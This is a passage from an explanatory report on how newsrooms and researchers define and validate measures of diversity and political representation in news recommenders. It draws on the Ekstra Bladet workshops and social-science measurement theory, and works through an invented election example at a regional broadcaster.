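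The available data also limited the measures, because the competition and the workshop prototypes could use only what the public log contained. But missing data doesn't explain every gap. Workshop participants valued reading time as much as clicks, yet none of the seven measures uses it, even though the log records how long people spent on each page.

### What the workshops could not supply

In an earlier study that Vrijenhoek cites, staff at the Dutch company DPG Media blamed commercial pressure for keeping journalistic values out of their recommenders. The Ekstra Bladet workshops had no deadline to produce a working system, but participants still struggled to turn their values into measures. Each abstract idea depended on another, so defining a "good recommendation" required defining "newsworthy", which required defining what matters today. Vrijenhoek advises showing people something concrete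 to criticise, even if it is knowingly too simple, and then repeating the process. In the thesis abstract, Vrijenhoek calls for "consciously imperfect solutions" that everyone involved understands and accepts.

Repeating the process won't necessarily bring in the interests of society. Participants mostly stayed with familiar ideas, such as relevance to the reader and a mix of topics. Vrijenhoek warns that a recommender which reflects editorial choices does not automatically benefit society, and doubts that a commercial newspaper dependent on advertising can be expected to monitor all the social effects of its software.

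The seven measures leave out two aims in the participants' own mission statement, controlling those in power and giving a voice to ordinary people. None of them records whether an article criticises a minister or quotes a tenant, although they do cover glamour photographs. A measure in the style of Alternative Voices could have covered the second aim, but someone would first have to label who speaks in each article.

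The findings come from one newspaper, and its staff joined by invitation, so people with other views may have been missing. Participants discussed much of the work in Danish, which the moderator does not speak, and often did not write down their thoughts when asked.

For *I must have clicked on something*, Einarsson, Petrucci and colleagues (2025) held six workshops with 24 readers in total. Each reader used a new account on Ekstra Bladet's site for two weeks, then saw six sets of recommendations. Two came from collaborative filtering, two from content-based models and two from the most-read list. After individual interviews, the readers compared their recommendations in a group and discussed what personalisation might mean for society.

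Readers judged the recommendations by personal relevance and by what they knew of the newspaper's business model and of algorithms elsewhere. Many of the measures from the staff workshops would miss those concerns. Readers also came to see themselves as partly responsible for the news they received, because their own clicks had shaped it. The staff had assumed this responsibility was the newsroom's. Vrijenhoek proposes showing the prototypes to readers next, and expects that they too will find it easier to explain what they want when they have something specific to disagree with.

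## A measurement procedure for a mixed team, applied to one example

The researchers had already programmed the split between hard and soft news when staff at Ekstra Bladet realised that it was not what they meant by newsworthiness. Social scientists have measured disputed ideas such as democracy, ideology and media bias for more than fifty years, and a team can use their procedure to catch such mistakes earlier. A widely cited version comes from *Measurement Validity*, by the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001).

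### From a contested idea to a score

Adcock and Collier distinguish four levels:

1. The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a word. For "diverse news" it includes many owners, many subjects, rival opinions and minority voices.
2. The systematised concept is the one meaning that a team chooses for its purpose and writes down as a definition.
3. Indicators are the things the team counts, with the rules for counting them.
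4. Scores are the results for particular cases, such as one reader's list on one day.

A team works down the levels to get a score, then back up to check it. An odd score may come from a fault in the counting rules or in the definition. For example, researchers who defined democracy by its procedures, such as free elections, noticed that in some Central and South American countries the army kept control of whole areas of policy after civilians took office. They added a requirement that the elected government have real power to govern. Adcock and Collier call this a friendly amendment because it keeps the core of the definition.

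The levels also separate two complaints that are easy to confuse. Suppose a newspaper reports a score of 0.10 for party balance and a critic objects. The critic may think that the software missed articles about party C, or that seats in parliament are the wrong target. More data can settle the first complaint, but the second is about what the newspaper should value. Adcock and Collier use "validity" only for the first, because a score can be right or wrong only relative to a definition. They don't think all definitions are equally good, though. A team should justify its definition by its purpose, and should not claim that the word "diversity" itself rules out the alternatives.

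*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that computer scientists often go straight from an idea to a formula, which makes disputes about values look like disputes about mathematics. Its main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The program's maker replied that a high rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Other researchers then proved that such a program can't meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were defending different ideas of fairness. There is the same kind of conflict between giving political parties equal room and giving them proportional room.

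Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt the procedure to generative AI, systems that produce text or images. They include what to count in the definition, so the next step only has to settle how to count it. For example, a team measuring text that demeans social groups would first list patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, and then decide whether linguists, members of those groups or a program should look for them. This order lets people who can't read code debate the part that affects them most. Wallach and colleagues also respond to the objection that developers have no time to talk to social scientists. They say developers can use the procedure alone, but that these conversations help most when a team is writing the definition and when it is checking the results.

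### How to test a measure

The names of validity tests vary, and Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". The names below follow Jacobs and Wallach, who stress that validity is always a matter of degree. Each test supplies one kind of evidence, and none is enough alone.

A measure is reliable if the same input gives the same result each time. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whose official effectiveness score went from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, although his teaching can hardly have changed that much. To test reliability, a newsroom could run its labelling program on the same 200 articles in March and June, since the supplier may have updated the model in between. If people do the labelling, the newsroom also needs to know how often two of them agree.

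A measure has face validity if its results look plausible. The American judges applied this test when they noticed that the FCC's index gave a community college's station more weight in New York than it gave the New York Times Company. The test is subjective, but anyone can apply it, and a measure that fails it is unlikely to pass the others.

A measure has content validity if it covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else. A count of politicians fails this test if the concept is the range of opinion on rents, because it leaves out tenants and landlords. How a team combines the parts also matters, since an average of Alternative Voices scores can hide the fact that some readers saw no minority voices.

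Convergent validity is whether the measure agrees with an established measure of the same thing. A broadcaster could compare its software's count of party quotations with trained people's count from the same bulletins. Agreement means little if both methods share a weakness. For example, two programs that use the same outdated list of politicians will agree while missing the same new candidates.

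A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't track something other than what it is meant to measure. The viewpoint diversity score in the Blendle test would probably fail this requirement, because half of it depended on the articles' broad subjects. Researchers could check by scoring a list of articles that cover many subjects but were all written by people with the same politics. A high score would show that the measure was tracking subjects.

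A measure has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the measure that should be related to it. In Lower Saxony, people who saw more about small parties knew more about those parties' candidates, so a good measure of party visibility should help to predict which candidates readers recognise. If it doesn't, the cause could be the definition, the counting or a mistaken expectation, and this test alone can't show which. Jacobs and Wallach also list hypothesis validity, which is whether the scores support what researchers already believe about the concept, but they concede that the two types are not always clearly distinct.

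Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. The Reuters Institute's *Personalised news* reports that some digital staff at the Swedish public broadcaster SR see its "Public Service Algorithm" as a "straitjacket". Some editors pin stories to the top or change their publication times to make them more visible. If a recommender uses publication time as a sign of freshness, changing those times corrupts its data.

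### An invented broadcaster before an election

In this invented example, Radio Carrow is the public broadcaster for the region around Carrow. Its news app recommends ten articles a day to each user. The region elects its parliament on 9 May 2027. Five parties, A to E, are standing, and E is new. The broadcaster wants to measure political representation in its recommendations during the last six weeks of the campaign.

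The first step is to settle who makes the decisions. *Recommenders with values*, in which BBC staff describe their own recommenders, treats the editorial, product and data science views of the BBC's values separately. Radio Carrow adds an outside researcher and a council of listeners to these three groups.

| Decision | Who decides | Whom they consult first |
|---|---|---|
| What "political representation" means, and the target | Editor-in-chief | Listeners' council, political editor, lawyer |
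| What to count | Political editor and researcher | Data scientists |
| How to count it | Data scientists | Researcher |
| Whether the count is good enough | Researcher, with two coders from outside the recommender team | Political editor |
| What to do about a poor score | Duty editor | Data scientist on call |

At its first meeting, the group defines political representation without discussing software. It lists what the term could mean: how much space each party gets, whether coverage is friendly or hostile, whether voters from every district appear, or whether people no party represents appear. The editor-in-chief chooses space for each party, because a public broadcaster has a duty to treat parties fairly during a campaign and because a recommender can correct an imbalance within a day. The broadcaster publishes the other meanings as a list of what the measure does not cover.

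*News diversity and recommendation systems*, by Joris, Colruyt and colleagues, proposes three questions that a team should settle before it measures anything. The team decides whether the media should reflect society or treat all categories equally, whether to measure the news that journalists produce, a service distributes or people consume, and which feature of the news counts. For the last two, Radio Carrow chooses to measure distributed news by party. It counts an article only when it reaches a user's screen, so articles that few people scroll down to have less influence on the result.

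The law limits the possible answers to the first question but doesn't settle it. As Joris and colleagues recount, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Manole and Others v. Moldova* (2009) that states must ensure access through television and radio to a range of opinion that reflects the country's political outlooks. The judgment didn't prescribe shares for each party, and the court had not yet ruled on personalised news online when Joris and colleagues wrote.

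**Indicator.** The team counts policy quotations. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) suggests writing a definition as a pattern with slots to fill, so that people and language models work from the same instructions. Radio Carrow's pattern has four slots: the speaker, their party, whether the article quotes or paraphrases them, and the policy question. An opponent's attack on party D doesn't count for D, and neither does an interview with D's leader about gardening.

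**Target.** Equal treatment would give each party 20%. Shares based on the last election result would give A 40%, B 30%, C 20%, D 10% and E nothing. The listeners' council wants equal shares, while the political editor thinks the largest party should get more room than a newcomer. The editor-in-chief averages the two sets of shares, which gives 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. No test can show that this compromise is correct, so the broadcaster publishes it with its reasons on 1 February, before anyone has calculated a score.

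To check the labelling, two coders separately read 300 passages from old articles and decide whether each contains a policy quotation. They agree on 270. Each says yes to about half, so they would agree on about 150 by chance, and their kappa is (270 − 150) / (300 − 150) = 0.80. They discuss the other 30 and clarify the labelling rules. At five minutes a passage, the reading takes each coder 25 hours.

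The coders then collect 60 quotations from each party, and the data scientists test how many of them the program finds. It finds 57 from A but only 36 from E, because it often mistakes the new party's candidates for ordinary residents. It rarely counts anything that isn't a policy quotation. The team divides each party's count by the share of that party's test quotations that the program found, the same kind of correction that Carrow's daily newspaper needed for its rent-cap articles. The first week's results follow, with each quotation counted every time the app displays it to a user.

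| Party | Program's count | Found in the check | Corrected count | Corrected share | Target | Share ÷ target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68,400 | 57 of 60 | 72,000 | 36% | 30% | 1.20 |
| B | 49,400 | 57 of 60 | 52,000 | 26% | 25% | 1.04 |
| C | 32,400 | 54 of 60 | 36,000 | 18% | 20% | 0.90 |
| D | 18,700 | 51 of 60 | 22,000 | 11% | 15% | 0.73 |
| E | 10,800 | 36 of 60 | 18,000 | 9% | 10% | 0.90 |

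**Threshold.** The broadcaster acts if a party's ratio falls below 0.8 or rises above 1.25. To justify these limits, the researcher scores the front pages that editors chose by hand in ten ordinary weeks and finds that the ratios of the four older parties always stayed between 0.84 and 1.19. Without the correction, the ratios would have been 1.27 for A, 0.69 for D and 0.60 for E, so the broadcaster would have acted on three parties and given the most help to E, which was close to its target. With the correction, only D falls outside the limits.

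The figure for E is still uncertain. With only 60 quotations in the check, the program's true success rate for E could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 72%. That puts E's ratio between 0.76 and 1.11, even if the other parties' counts are exact. The coders would need about 240 quotations to be fairly sure that the ratio is above 0.8, and a new party may not have given that many. But few articles quote E in a week, so the coders can read them all and correct the labels by hand.

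**Response.** Radio Carrow decides in advance how to respond to a poor score, because staff at Ekstra Bladet wondered what they could do about one. The duty editor first looks at the candidate pool. If D's share of the quotations is low there too, the newsroom has neglected D and needs to send a reporter. In this case D has 16% of the quotations in the pool, so the recommender is the cause. The editor fills two of the ten places by hand with articles that quote D until the ratio recovers. The editor-in-chief can suspend the rule, for instance if coverage of a flood has to quote the governing party's ministers, but must publish the reason.

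**Revision.** The coders repeat their check on 12 April, because new candidates and issues will have changed the program's error rates. The team can correct counting errors at any time, but it can't change the definition or the target before the election. Both expire after the election, and the team meets on 7 June to write new ones.

Several other tests could change the measure by then. The listeners' council might object that a total over all users hides people who saw only one party, which is a problem of content validity. The data scientists could answer by also reporting how many regular users saw every party during the week. The coders should look for reporters who add a line without substance from party D to raise its count, since the measure itself would have caused that. A survey after the vote could test whether users who saw more of D recognised more of its candidates.

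### Evidence from teams that tried to work together

In November 2019, 22 researchers from computer science, communication, law and other fields met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) then wrote the manifesto *Diversity in News Recommendations*. It has five recommendations:

- research across disciplines on news recommenders and diversity
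- a legal basis for researchers to use companies' data
- a stronger role for public values in recommenders
- rules that let several recommender systems exist side by side
- a joint laboratory

Bernstein and colleagues want computer scientists to discuss social theory and social scientists to learn how the algorithms work, so that they can create measures together. They don't expect this to produce a single definition of diversity. They reject two common ways of collaborating, which are dividing the problem into a technical part and a social part, and treating the other discipline as a service provider.

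They also list what a newsroom must hand over before anyone can assess political viewpoints: the articles, any existing labels with an account of how people made them, representative data on users, and a record of exactly how the site presented each article. Several organisations should supply data for the same period, which should be long enough to smooth out extraordinary events. Radio Carrow would have to ignore that last point because it wants to study an election, which is an extraordinary event. The recommendations are expert opinion, and nobody at the workshop tested whether joint teams produce better measures.

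Joris and colleagues were part of #NewsDNA, a project at Ghent University in Belgium that brought together communication scholars, computer scientists, lawyers and computational linguists. The linguists wanted software to recognise the events in an article, such as an arrest, who took part in them and where they happened. The recommender could then link all articles about the same event and suggest others about neighbouring events.

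There too, the disciplines had to agree on a definition, because the software needs one to identify events. A short list of event types leaves out many events, and a long list contains types so rare that a program has too few examples to learn from. A program trained on a month of terrorism coverage may also do worse the next month, when the main story is immigration. The paper sets out the project's concept and reports no results from a working recommender. The plan, also published as the book chapter *News Diversity and Recommendation Systems*, was presented at a summer school workshop in 2019 to get comments from other disciplines.

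Evidence from inside a company is less encouraging. For *Balancing Needs and Values* (2026), van Es and Nguyen held workshops and interviews with journalists, editors, chief editors and technical staff at a leading Dutch online news platform. They don't name the platform, but the company is probably DPG Media, because van Es also co-led a project with DPG, *Beyond clicks! Value-driven recommendations*, that planned to identify values, turn them into metrics and test recommenders against them.

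The staff tended to prioritize technical features that served immediate business goals. Van Es and Nguyen attribute this to practical reasons, not to ill will or a refusal to consider other values. They also found that some people distrusted or misunderstood recommenders, and call for more dialogue between the groups.

AI4Media's *Factsheet Industry workshop* (2023) describes some such practical reasons. Staff from six European media organisations met in April 2022 and described editorial values as hard to turn into metrics. The work requires money, skills, time to experiment, and close cooperation between editors and developers, which is harder if an outside company supplies the recommender. Existing benchmarks also mostly reward clicks. *Where are the Values?* (2024), a review of research on news recommenders, identified 40 values but found that researchers, too, often tested their algorithms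 for accuracy without measuring the values themselves.

This suggests that teams favour clicks partly because they already have a measure, a log and years of earlier results for them. An editor who asks for political balance has nothing comparable to show. Radio Carrow's ratio of 0.73 for party D would give that editor a number to set beside the click rate. The measure would still need 25 hours from each coder, which a manager under pressure could easily cut.

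### Which steps people have tried

| Step | Tried | Only proposed for news recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a definition | Ekstra Bladet's staff, in co-design sessions | A written definition, open to outsiders, before anyone writes code |
| Choose a target | Einarsson and colleagues used the editors' selection | A target that a newsroom publishes before it sees any scores |
| Check labels against people | Kunjar and colleagues and others, in research | A newsroom's regular check, with separate error rates for each party |
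| Test validity | Jesse and colleagues compared scores with people's perceptions of films and recipes | The full set of tests on one news measure |
| Set a threshold for action | The FCC, for media mergers | A threshold that changes a recommender's output |
| Fix a date for revision | The Australian regulator, which updates its data every year | A definition and target that expire |

Aftenposten's minimum number of opinion pieces in the candidate pool comes closest to Radio Carrow's planned response, but that minimum doesn't depend on a score.

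No newsroom appears to have published a trial of the whole procedure, so its benefits for news are still unproven. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the tests can take a lot of time. Wallach and colleagues add that better measurements will not necessarily improve how organisations build or use their systems.
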